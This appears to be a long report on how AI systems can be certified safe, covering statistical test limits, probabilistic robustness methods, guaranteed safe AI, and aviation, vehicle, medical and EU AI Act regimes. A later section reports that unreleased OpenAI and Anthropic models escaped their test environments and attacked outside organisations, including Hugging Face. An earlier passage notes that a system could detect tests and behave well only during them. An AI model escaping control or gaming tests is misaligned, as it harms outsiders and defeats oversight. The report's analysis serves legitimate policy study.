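Some of the competition's problems work this way, but the changes are still small. In the camera problems, the camera moves by about 0.01 millimetres or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A knock to a car's windscreen could easily move the camera a hundred times as far. Another set of problems uses a second neural network to draw slanted versions of handwritten digits. Several tools settled all 72 problems in that set, but their proofs apply only to the slanted digits the second network can draw.

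Text has a similar gap. One of the two classifiers in the sentence problems detects people asking whether they are talking to a robot. In these problems, another model converts rewordings of a sentence into lists of 30 numbers, and the tool checks every point in a box around them. Many points in the box probably correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. A proof also doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box.

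### The limit from an unbroken run of passes

Where a proof is out of reach, a certifier can use random tests. Suppose a system fails each test independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper limit on p, the certifier finds the value at which an unbroken run of passes would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

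For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 passes, the limit is 0.1%. A limit of one in a billion would require three billion passes, the same problem that leads to Butler and Finelli's million-year tests.

Now suppose that the braking system has passed 3,000 tests, of which 30 were in fog. If fog also makes up 1% of its encounters with pedestrians in use, the limit of 0.1% applies. The maker then sells the car in a region where the share is 40%. Thirty passes in fog leave open a failure rate of up to 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, in fog. In the worst case that the evidence allows, the system never fails in clear weather and fails in 9.5% of foggy encounters. The limit for the new region is therefore

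0.4 × 9.5% = 3.8%

With the same software and test results, the failure rate that a certificate could guarantee is 38 times as high. A certificate that gave only the 0.1% figure would mislead buyers in the foggy region.

A different division of the tests changes what the maker can promise.

| Passes in clear weather | Passes in fog | Limit if 1% of use is in fog | Limit if 40% of use is in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
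| 2,970 | 30 | 0.10% | 3.8% |
| 1,800 | 1,200 | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.06% |

With 3,000 passes in each of the two kinds of weather, the limit stays at or below 0.1% for any mix of them. This would suit a foreseeable-conditions rule, since the maker would not have to predict where customers will drive. But covering 50 conditions this way would require 150,000 tests. If engineers knew that fog was the hardest condition, 3,000 passes in fog alone would be enough, but they rarely know which condition is hardest for software.

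The formula also assumes independent tests. If a laboratory runs all 30 fog tests on one morning with the same mannequin, they may provide little more evidence than one test, and the limit after one pass is 95%. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the overall limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. If the developer corrects that failure and repeats the same tests, they are no longer a random sample, because the developer has fitted the system to them.

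In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. They conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles under the same conditions. That conclusion is fair, but the evidence for it is fairly weak, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. The 95% upper confidence bound is three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result might stop holding if human drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive around them.

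### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based on a numerical limit of this kind. In the first stage, an authority publicly sets δ, the highest failure probability it will accept, and ε, the domain of input variation in which that limit must hold. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. In the second stage, the developer estimates the failure rate and compares it with δ.

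The estimate uses two existing methods. The first, RoMA, examines one input at a time:

1. It makes many random variations of the input, such as a picture of a pedestrian, within the domain.
2. It runs the network on each variation and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and checks again.
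4. It uses the bell curve to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's score will exceed a set threshold.

Suppose 1,000 hazy versions of a picture give wrong-answer scores that average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the chance of exceeding it is about one in a billion. The zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of 0.3% for the same 1,000 passes. RoMA's figure is much lower because the method assumes that the bell curve still holds far above any score in the sample.

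If that assumption is wrong, the result can be far too low. For example, one hazy version in 2,000 might hide the pedestrian's outline completely and push the wrong score to 0.9. The true failure rate would then be at least one in 2,000, but a sample of 1,000 would include none of these versions about 61% of the time. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system can be certified.

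The second method, gRoMA, repeats this for many random inputs of one kind, such as pictures containing pedestrians, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error. With n pictures, the probability that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).

#### The check against exact counts

Levy and Perl cite an earlier comparison of RoMA with an exact method, which divides the inputs into regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe and adds up their sizes. On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates took under 16 minutes and differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1%. The exact method took hours, and on slightly larger networks it timed out after a day.

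The same research tested a language model on sentences with random typing errors. The scores failed the test for a bell curve, yet RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94% in two cases where the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. That accuracy is good for failure rates of around 6%, but it is little evidence that the method works at one in a billion, where an error of a tenth of a percentage point would be a million times the limit. In the second case RoMA slightly overestimated robustness, so a certifier should not treat its estimated failure rate as an upper limit.

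#### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a proof of concept for an automatic braking system, which uses no measurements from a real car. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation and divide it among three causes of failure: glare, a scratched or obstructed lens, and electronic noise in the sensor. The total risk is the sum of the three failure probabilities, each weighted by how often its condition occurs. A regulator can set a separate limit for each cause, and a developer whose system fails can see which cause to address.

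Such a strict limit requires an impractically large sample. At the 99% confidence that Levy and Perl suggest, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures to reduce the margin to 10⁻⁹. Testing a billion pictures a second would take 73 years, not counting the variations of each picture. Levy and Perl accept that the inequality is conservative, but without assumptions about how the scores vary between pictures, no inequality could reduce the number below about 4.6 billion. For a limit of one in 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires only 2.3 million.

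The units also differ, because the limit is per hour while gRoMA measures failures per picture. Anyone comparing the two would have to convert one into the other, as Pai did for taxiing aircraft, and account for failures that persist from one picture to the next.

Averaging over pictures can hide a serious weakness, as it does in agent benchmarks. gRoMA also starts only from pictures that the network already labels correctly, so its result leaves out any pedestrian whom the system misses in perfect conditions. The certifier would have to add the ordinary error rate separately.

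Levy and Perl make clear that the certificate applies only within the domain, and fog is not among their three causes. They suggest a runtime monitor that makes the car stop safely when conditions leave the domain, but this again relies on a monitor, which can miss thin haze.

If the scores don't fit a bell curve, Levy and Perl propose narrowing the domain until they do and marking the rest as uncertified. For a language model, that could mean certifying it for replaced words but not for typing errors. But users will still make typing errors, and hurried wording was the change that most harmed the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested. The method's limits would then determine which conditions the certificate covers.

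The first stage is the stronger half of the proposal. It requires an authority to state publicly how much failure it accepts and under which conditions. This stage would work just as well with the zero-failure formula or another estimate. The second stage needs no access to a model's weights, so an outside laboratory could repeat the test after every update.

### Sampling dangerous cases more often

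Rare-event methods reduce the number of tests by concentrating on situations where the system is most likely to fail. Suppose fog makes up 1% of encounters, and the braking system fails in one foggy encounter in 1,000 and never in clear weather. Ordinary simulation would produce about one failure in 100,000 runs. Simulating only foggy encounters would produce about one in 1,000, and the tester would count each as a hundredth of a failure, because fog is a hundred times as common in the simulation as in use. Both methods estimate the same overall rate, but the second needs only 1% of the runs.

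A program can also learn which situations to sample. In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *Nature* such a method for testing self-driving cars. The simulated cars around the test vehicle drove normally most of the time, but a trained model controlled when one of them did something dangerous, such as cutting in. After correcting for how rare these manoeuvres are on real roads, the researchers could estimate crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic.

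The correction is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are accurate. If fog is twice as common as the tester assumed, the estimated rate in the example above is half what it should be. An unrealistic simulator causes a worse problem, because the size of the error is unknown and more runs do not reduce it. The error margin of a rare-event estimate covers only random sampling error within the simulator.

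A program that has learned to search for one kind of failure can also miss another. If it mostly tests cars cutting in, it may hardly ever test low sun on a wet road. The estimate will then be too low, and its error margin will probably look reassuringly narrow.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the missing condition

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend guarantees from a network's output to its effects on the world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that the system violates it.

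For the braking system, the specification might be that the car never hits a pedestrian it had room to avoid. The world model would describe how people move, how well tyres grip and how fog changes the camera's picture.

The main argument for the proposal is that any test assumes its inputs resemble those in use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to rule out a system that detects a test and behaves well only while it lasts. A proof would avoid this weakness because it would cover the system's behaviour on all the inputs in the model, whether or not they look like a test.

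They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But engineers learned part of that theory from bridges whose designers had overlooked something. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 65 km/h. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds, but not for wind making the deck twist.

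In the same way, a world model can leave out the condition that matters. Ariane's programmers believed that the variables they left unprotected could not grow too large, and a proof based on that belief would have been valid but useless. To guard against this danger, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of what could happen. They also allow for several models, weighted by how likely each is to be right. This helps when experts disagree about a known condition, but not when every model omits the condition.

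A world model can also include too wide a range of conditions. If it allows any visibility down to zero, no system that relies on a camera can pass unless the car hardly moves. To certify a useful car, someone has to exclude the worst fog from the model, and so must decide how severe the conditions should be, just as whoever writes a harshest-conditions rule must. Setting these limits is harder still for an AI agent that works with people, since its world model would have to include how they might react to what it does.

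An incomplete world model can still be useful because its assumptions are explicit and a runtime monitor can check them. But if the model left out the possibility of a sticker in front of the camera, the monitor would have no assumption about it to check.

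## What current standards and laws require

A proof or statistical limit holds only for the conditions it covers, and under most current standards and laws the developer chooses those conditions. The table compares thirteen regimes, some of them laws and the rest voluntary standards or services that a buyer or regulator may require. The last column names the rule that each regime most resembles: test-environment, declared-domain, foreseeable-conditions or harshest-conditions.

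| Regime | Who names the conditions | Reach beyond intended use | Who tests | When conditions change | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft equipment (DO-160) | The standard sets severities; the maker picks a category | None | Maker | New location may need new tests | Harshest |
| Aircraft software (DO-178C) | Applicant, in its requirements | Abnormal inputs | Applicant; authority reviews | New review for a new aircraft | Declared |
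| Aircraft machine learning (EASA proposals) | Applicant | Edge cases and inputs outside the domain | Applicant; authority reviews | Monitoring in service | Declared |
| Car hazards without a fault (ISO 21448) | Carmaker | Foreseeable misuse, unknown scenarios | Carmaker | Monitoring and new analysis | Foreseeable |
| Trained models in cars (ISO/PAS 8800) | Carmaker | Mostly through ISO 21448 | Carmaker | Monitoring and retraining | Declared |
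| Autonomous products (UL 4600) | Developer | Foreseeable misuse, leaving the domain | Developer; independent assessor reviews | Updated safety case | Declared |
| UN rules on automated driving | Manufacturer | Critical and failure situations | Manufacturer; authority confirms | Reports from service | Declared |
| US medical devices (FDA) | Maker, in the labelling | Foreseeable user errors | Maker; FDA reviews | New submission or agreed plan | Declared |
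| EU AI Act | Provider | Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Mostly the provider | Monitoring; reassessment if the system changes | Foreseeable |
| AI in safety functions (ISO/IEC 22440) | Developer, in a hazard analysis | Foreseeable misuse | Developer, often with an assessor | New hazard analysis | Foreseeable |
| Continuous auditing (ETSI TS 104 008) | Whichever law or standard applies | The same | Provider's automated tools | A new audit cycle | None of its own |
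| BSI's language-model test | Customer's intended use | Little | BSI | A new test, if the customer orders one | Test-environment |
| Australian government AI | Government agency | Extreme conditions | Agency | Separate monitoring criteria | Harshest |

### Aircraft

Aviation has one standard for the physical equipment and another for the software inside it. DO-160, from the US standards body RTCA, covers the equipment, with tests for temperature, altitude, humidity, vibration, salt fog, lightning and other stresses. For each test, the manufacturer picks a category that matches where the equipment will be installed, and the category sets how severe the test is. A computer in a heated cabin therefore gets a milder cold test than one in an unheated tail. The equipment has to work at the extremes of its category, so DO-160 is close to the harshest-conditions rule, with some tailoring to location.

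RTCA's DO-178C (2011) covers aircraft software. The applicant writes requirements for the software, then tests it with valid and abnormal inputs. The tests with abnormal inputs, called robustness tests, include values outside the allowed range, corrupted data from other systems, start-up under abnormal conditions, arithmetic overflow and tasks that exceed their allotted time. A company that moves existing software to a different aircraft also has to review whether the old safety evidence still applies. The Ariane project skipped this step, and an overflow destroyed the Ariane 501 rocket.

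Robustness tests depend on knowing which inputs are abnormal. An airspeed of minus 400 knots is plainly wrong, but checking the pixels in a picture of fog one by one would reveal nothing out of range, because each has a brightness between 0 and 255, as in a clear picture. DO-178C comes closest to the declared-domain rule because the applicant's requirements define the normal range, though it goes further by requiring tests outside that range.

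The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is trying to extend this approach to machine learning. In 2024 it issued guidance for systems that assist or work alongside a person, and in November 2025 it released a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, for comment. Under the 2024 guidance, the applicant lists the parameters of the model's operational design domain with their ranges and shows that the training and test data cover them. The applicant then tests the trained model in adverse conditions, such as edge cases, and plans how to record data in service. This is a declared-domain rule, but it gives more attention to the edges of the domain than most such rules do. The guidance assumes that the model stops learning before it is used in flight.

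### Road vehicles

A camera system that misses a pedestrian in haze may have no broken parts or coding mistakes. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics, does not cover this kind of hazard, so ISO published a separate standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. Under ISO 21448, haze is a "triggering condition" that exposes an insufficiency in the function.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the carmaker knows about them. The carmaker analyses the known hazardous ones, improves the system or restricts its use, and tests again. It also looks for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example through long road trials. It must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep looking for new hazards after release.

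ISO 21448 comes closest to the foreseeable-conditions rule because it covers foreseeable misuse and requires a search for conditions nobody has listed. It leaves deliberate attacks to other standards. The carmaker chooses the level of acceptable risk. If it accepts one serious miss in ten million kilometres, then by the zero-failure formula it would need about 30 million kilometres without a serious miss to be 95% confident that the rate is within that limit.

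ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for trained models in cars. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less consensus than a full ISO standard. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the carmaker to define the model's input space, plan datasets to cover it, and combine test results with other evidence into an argument that the model is safe enough. These requirements cover the model within the input space the carmaker defines, and ISO 21448 supplements them for the whole car.

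UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, relies entirely on a safety case, in which the developer must support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning (National Academies, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, 2025). For example, the developer of a self-driving car might claim that it never drives too fast for the visibility. The evidence would include tests of how well the car measures visibility, and an independent assessor would check whether those tests included thin haze. The standard sets no fixed road test or pass mark. The developer declares the conditions the car is designed for, but the safety case must also cover what happens when the car leaves them.

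The United Nations has now taken the same approach. In June 2026 its vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a regulation for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, and a technical regulation that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

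The approval regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the participating countries on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them object.

The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service reports than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a co-chair of the drafting group cited in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must still test with credible methods such as simulation and track driving, S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs explains how to define the ODD, how authorities can run confirmatory tests, and which incidents manufacturers must report. The guidance covers critical situations and failures as well as ordinary driving.

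*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the US law firm Sidley, notes that the technical regulation sets no single performance figure. A safety case can deal with floods or roadworks better than a short list of track tests, because the manufacturer must explain how the car handles each hazard it may meet. But two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and in September 2026 officials were still revising the guidance that might reduce such differences. China's representative told the drafting group that the country's own regulation would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA regards the UN rules as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

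### Whether a trained system can keep to its domain

Most of these regimes rely on a runtime monitor or a person to detect when the system leaves the declared domain. The National Academies panel doubts that trained systems can do this reliably. A monitor that uses a camera and a trained model to detect bad weather depends on equipment that bad weather impairs. Tesla's degradation detector seems to have had this weakness.

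The panel adds that staying within the domain is not enough, because an input can be inside the domain and still unfamiliar. It calls roads and hospitals open worlds, where new objects or diseases keep appearing. The panel therefore wants each trained component to have a novelty detector, a kind of unfamiliar-input monitor, and wants developers to collect data on new objects and retrain continually. It also wants systems to act cautiously while they are uncertain. For example, a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can.

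A novelty detector can also miss new objects, because training teaches a model only the features it needs to tell known objects apart. If a new object differs from them in some other way, the model may represent it as something familiar, and the detector then raises no alarm. Developers can test the detector on new objects held back from training, but nobody can check before release whether these resemble the new objects that will turn up later.

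Like Wiesbrock, the panel proposes separate error limits for different parts of the domain, with stricter limits where a mistake would do more harm. A separate team would collect the test data. The panel also suggests having several teams write the data requirements independently, and it treats close agreement between them as an important sign that the requirements are right. Agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the teams could all forget the same kind of weather, just as Knight and Leveson's separate program versions failed on the same inputs.

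The panel found that, overall, current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. It recommends redesigning the components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the domain. If the panel is right, a developer cannot yet meet a strict declared-domain rule with a trained component alone and has to rely on other parts of the system to catch its errors.

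### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a medical device for the conditions of use in its labelling, which the maker writes. The maker runs the tests and the FDA reviews the results. A company could seek permission to sell a sepsis model only for adults in emergency departments, and it would then need evidence for those patients but would not need any for children or people in intensive care. This is a declared-domain rule, although the FDA also expects makers to deal with foreseeable user errors.

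A maker normally needs a new FDA review before it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A model that needs frequent retraining could therefore require repeated reviews. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI describe the changes and how the maker will carry out and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain a tumour detector on images from a new scanner and commit to releasing the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the old one. The device must stay within its intended use.

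Such a plan covers changes to the model but not drift. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encouraged makers to monitor for drift. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the way AI devices perform in practice, which suggests it had not settled on a method.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Others are products, or safety components of products, that fall under the laws listed in Annex I.

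Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which are listed in Section B of Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved machinery to Section B too. Sector laws will later incorporate corresponding requirements. The requirements for the braking system therefore come mainly from vehicle law. A sepsis model sold to European hospitals would probably have to meet the Act's own requirements, because medical devices remain in Section A.

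The provider, usually the company that develops the system, specifies the conditions in the system's "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, the technical documentation and any sales material. Because sales material counts, it is harder for a provider to declare a narrow domain and advertise a wide one. If the instructions limit a sepsis model to adult wards but the brochure promises results "in any department", a regulator can hold the provider to the brochure's wider claim.

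Article 9 of the Act goes further by requiring the provider to assess reasonably foreseeable risks both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Suppose the hospital's records software displays the sepsis score for every patient, including children. Doctors will probably look at the children's scores. The provider would have to consider this risk, but it could respond by hiding the score for children instead of making the model accurate for them.

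White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticizes the definition of misuse for not explaining whose intention counts. That criticism seems too strong, because the definition of intended purpose refers to the provider. The term "reasonably foreseeable" is vaguer, because the Act does not state how likely a misuse must be to count, or whether a provider can ignore one that would be rare but deadly.

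#### Article 15 and robustness

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout its life. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment.

The second phrase, read alone, could support a harshest-conditions rule, since a system that fails in the worst foreseeable conditions might have been made more resilient. But the article specifies no conditions, test or failure rate. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is to "encourage". The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, which under Article 13 must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy or robustness. A provider could therefore comply by disclosing that a model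 performs poorly in some setting, if the remaining performance is "appropriate".

The article also accepts safe failure, because it lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to achieve robustness. It separately requires resilience against attempts to exploit a system's weaknesses, such as tampering with training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and argues that legal terms and machine-learning research need to be better aligned. The Act's requirements for assessing risk come closest to the foreseeable-conditions rule, while its performance requirements lean towards the declared-domain rule.

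#### Who tests, and where

For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance. Some biometric systems need a check by a notified body, an outside organization that a national authority has approved. Products in Section A follow their own sector's procedure. The European Union clarified in the July amendment that high-risk AI does not by itself make a notified body mandatory for a product if its sector's law lets the manufacturer rely on agreed standards.

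The Act also allows, but does not require, a provider to test in real-world conditions before release. Outside supervised programmes, it originally allowed this only for Annex III systems. The authorities must approve the provider's test plan, and in most cases participants must consent. The July amendment extended the option to products in Section A, and member states may set up frameworks for testing cars, aircraft and the other products in Section B.

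The line between development and real-world testing can be hard to draw. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* gives the example of a model that runs silently in a hospital, collecting live data without showing its results to doctors. This may count as a real-world test if it tests the model for its intended purpose, while a purely technical check may still count as development. Silent running is one of the best ways to measure a medical model's failure rate without influencing treatment, so a hospital that wants good evidence may take on more legal duties than one that tests only on old records.

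#### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of the main high-risk requirements applies yet. The July amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. One reason was that the technical standards were late, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them. European standards bodies are writing these standards to give providers concrete ways to comply. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Until the standards are published, a provider has to decide for itself what Article 15 means by "appropriate".

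The requirements will also not apply to many systems already on sale. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without further certification until it significantly changes the design, at which point the full requirements apply. This spares companies from recertifying old products, but drift does not count as a design change. A sepsis model first sold in 2027 could stay on sale for years with the same weights, exempt from the high-risk rules, even as its accuracy declined.

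Providers of systems that the rules cover must monitor performance after release and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning can change without one in ways the provider specified at the first assessment. The Commission can no longer impose a standard template for monitoring plans, but it must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This lets a hospital supplier design monitoring around its own product, but makes plans from different suppliers harder to compare.

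### Does the research exemption cover escaped agents?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act applied to the tests.

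Article 2(8), quoted by the law firm activeMind.legal, exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a system or model is on the market or in service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An escape does not clearly count as real-world testing, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Neither company had planned to test an attack on a stranger's servers. A separate exemption, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but it would be hard to apply to a model that a company means to sell.

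The Commission has suggested two grounds for applying the Act despite the exclusion. In September, it told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. In October, an official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The first ground depends on how the company uses the model and the second on where the harm occurs, so they could give different answers for a model that is heavily used internally but never escapes.

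Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case decisions do not give enough legal certainty. If the exemption covers such incidents, he wants the Act updated, because he thinks the risk begins when the technology exists, not when the public can buy it. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues that the current text already applies when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and operates in the real world.

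The plainer reading of the first sentence supports lawyers who consider tests exempt, because the models were unreleased. Uuk's reading better fits the purpose of the second sentence, because the law would still cover tests that can affect outsiders. A court would have to choose between the two readings, and none has yet done so.

The Commission may be able to avoid the question of the escaped model's legal status. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would make the case more about the company's precautions. The same people expected formal proceedings as early as December 2026, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

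The dispute exposes a timing gap that matters for certification. Every regime in the table concentrates on planned tests before release or on conditions after it, but these agents met real operating conditions while their developers were still collecting the evidence for any certificate.

### New assurance schemes

Some companies want independent evidence before the law requires it. The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three services on 14 October 2026, described in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One follows the EU Act's procedure for high-risk biometric systems, but for now it only prepares companies for certification because BSI is not yet a notified body. Another assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product and leads to a certificate.

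The remaining service tests finished language-model applications, such as chatbots, for qualities such as correctness, consistency with facts and toxicity. It usefully covers the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards as well as the model. But the listed measures describe the quality of the answers without setting a range of conditions in which it must hold. For example, a chatbot that does well on tidy questions could still do badly when users write in a hurry. The service is therefore closest to the test-environment rule, except that an independent tester replaces the developer.

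ISO/IEC 22440 covers AI that carries out or supports a safety function, the area in which Fresz and colleagues found no standardised route. It builds on a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which divides AI technology into technology that existing safety standards can cover as they are, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known set of methods is sufficient. The series extends the approach of IEC 61508, which requires developers to identify hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, so it belongs with the standards that use the foreseeable-conditions rule.

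The specification ETSI TS 104 008, from the European telecommunications standards body, addresses certificates that go out of date. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that the provider turns its legal and other requirements into measurable limits. Software then collects logs, test results and data samples and compares them with the limits. The process repeats on a fixed schedule, or when someone updates the model, the data drifts or performance looks abnormal. The provider can assess the results itself or give an outside auditor access to the evidence, and a certification body can base its certificate on current data.

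This is the only regime in the table designed around changing conditions, but it detects only changes in what it measures. For example, an audit of the kidney models at the veterans' hospitals would have missed their drift if it had measured only how well they ranked patients. The specification also takes its conditions from other rules, so if a rule is weak, an audit would check only that rule, no matter how often it ran.

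Australia's government has come closest to stating the harshest-conditions rule for AI. *Statement 28* of its technical standard for government agencies requires them to test a system's reliability through stress testing over an extended period, simulated edge cases and operation under "extreme conditions". Agencies must also inject faults and try harmful inputs. The statement recommends, but does not require, deliberate attempts to break the system's security.

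An extended test could catch an error that builds up with running time, like the one in the Patriot's clock. But the criteria do not define "extreme" or set a passing result. An agency could run its benefits chatbot at ten times the usual traffic and call that extreme, without testing any questions from applicants who write poor English.

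## Should certification require the harshest foreseeable conditions?

Few current rules require a developer to show that an AI system is safe in the harshest conditions it could face. Whether more rules should require this depends on what tests in those conditions can prove, and on who would be harmed if nobody ran them.

### The case for the rule

Developers who choose their own tests tend to choose convenient ones. The Ariane team left the real guidance units out of its flight simulations partly because the test signals would not be precise enough. A developer may also be better off not knowing about a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, consider a company that tests whether criminals could use its model for hacking. If they could, and the company can't prevent it, the company has to admit that it is knowingly releasing such a model. A carmaker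 has a similar reason not to measure how often its system misses pedestrians in fog. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead such tests.

Buyers can't easily correct the problem, because they can't test a car's pedestrian braking in fog before paying for it. Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, accepts that customers will pay for safety as AI enters more critical uses, but argues that markets and institutions adapt too slowly to be relied on. A published fog rating might help buyers as much as a ban on weak systems would, but it would help pedestrians less, because they don't choose which cars they encounter.

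The case for requiring tests in the harshest foreseeable conditions is stronger when a system has many identical copies, because a fault in the software of one car is present in every car that runs the same software. The cost of finding the fault is also spread over more units. A test programme that costs $20 million adds $20 to the price of each of a million cars, but $40,000 to the price of each of 500 hospital robots.

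Another argument for this requirement is fairness. Narayanan and Kapoor write that developers should bear some of the social costs of harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones, though they know of no legal tool to enforce this. By the same reasoning, a company that earns money from drivers in both Spain and Scotland should show that its brakes work in both climates.

These are good arguments for testing widely and for letting someone other than the developer choose the tests, but they do not by themselves justify requiring a test at the extreme. Such a requirement makes sense only if a failure at the extreme would be damaging enough to matter despite being rare, or if a pass there implies a pass in milder conditions. Both are largely true of a motor in a nuclear plant. The second is generally false for software, so the case for extreme tests of AI depends mainly on how much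 damage a failure would do.

### Manheim's metal rod

Any such rule also needs a definition of "safe". In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023), David Manheim argues that the word means nothing without a standard that the system could fail. Manheim's example is a metal rod that its maker rates to hold a certain load for a certain time within a temperature range, all of which a laboratory can test. The rod may be acceptable in one temperature range and not in another, and it passes or fails for a particular application.

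Language models have no such ratings. Testers look for known kinds of failure, but nobody has written down what the model must do, what it must not do and where people must not use it. Manheim concludes that a released model is unsafe unless its developer has stated what it is safe for, verified that it meets a relevant standard and told users not to use it for anything else.

This supports the declared-domain rule better than the harshest-conditions rule. The maker of a rod does not have to show that the rod holds in a furnace, as long as its rating excludes furnaces and the buyer can read that rating.

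Several commenters on the post objected. One imagined two identical cars with identical rods, where a safety standard exists for only one of the rods. The cars are equally safe, although using the rod that has no standard would be unwise. Another pointed out that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe, even though there is no standard for bears. Manheim agreed that a thing can be safe without anyone knowing it, and suggested a narrower claim, that if nobody can say in what specific ways a system might be unsafe, nobody can claim that it is safe in those ways. The narrower claim is enough for certification, because a certificate is a statement of what someone knows about a product.

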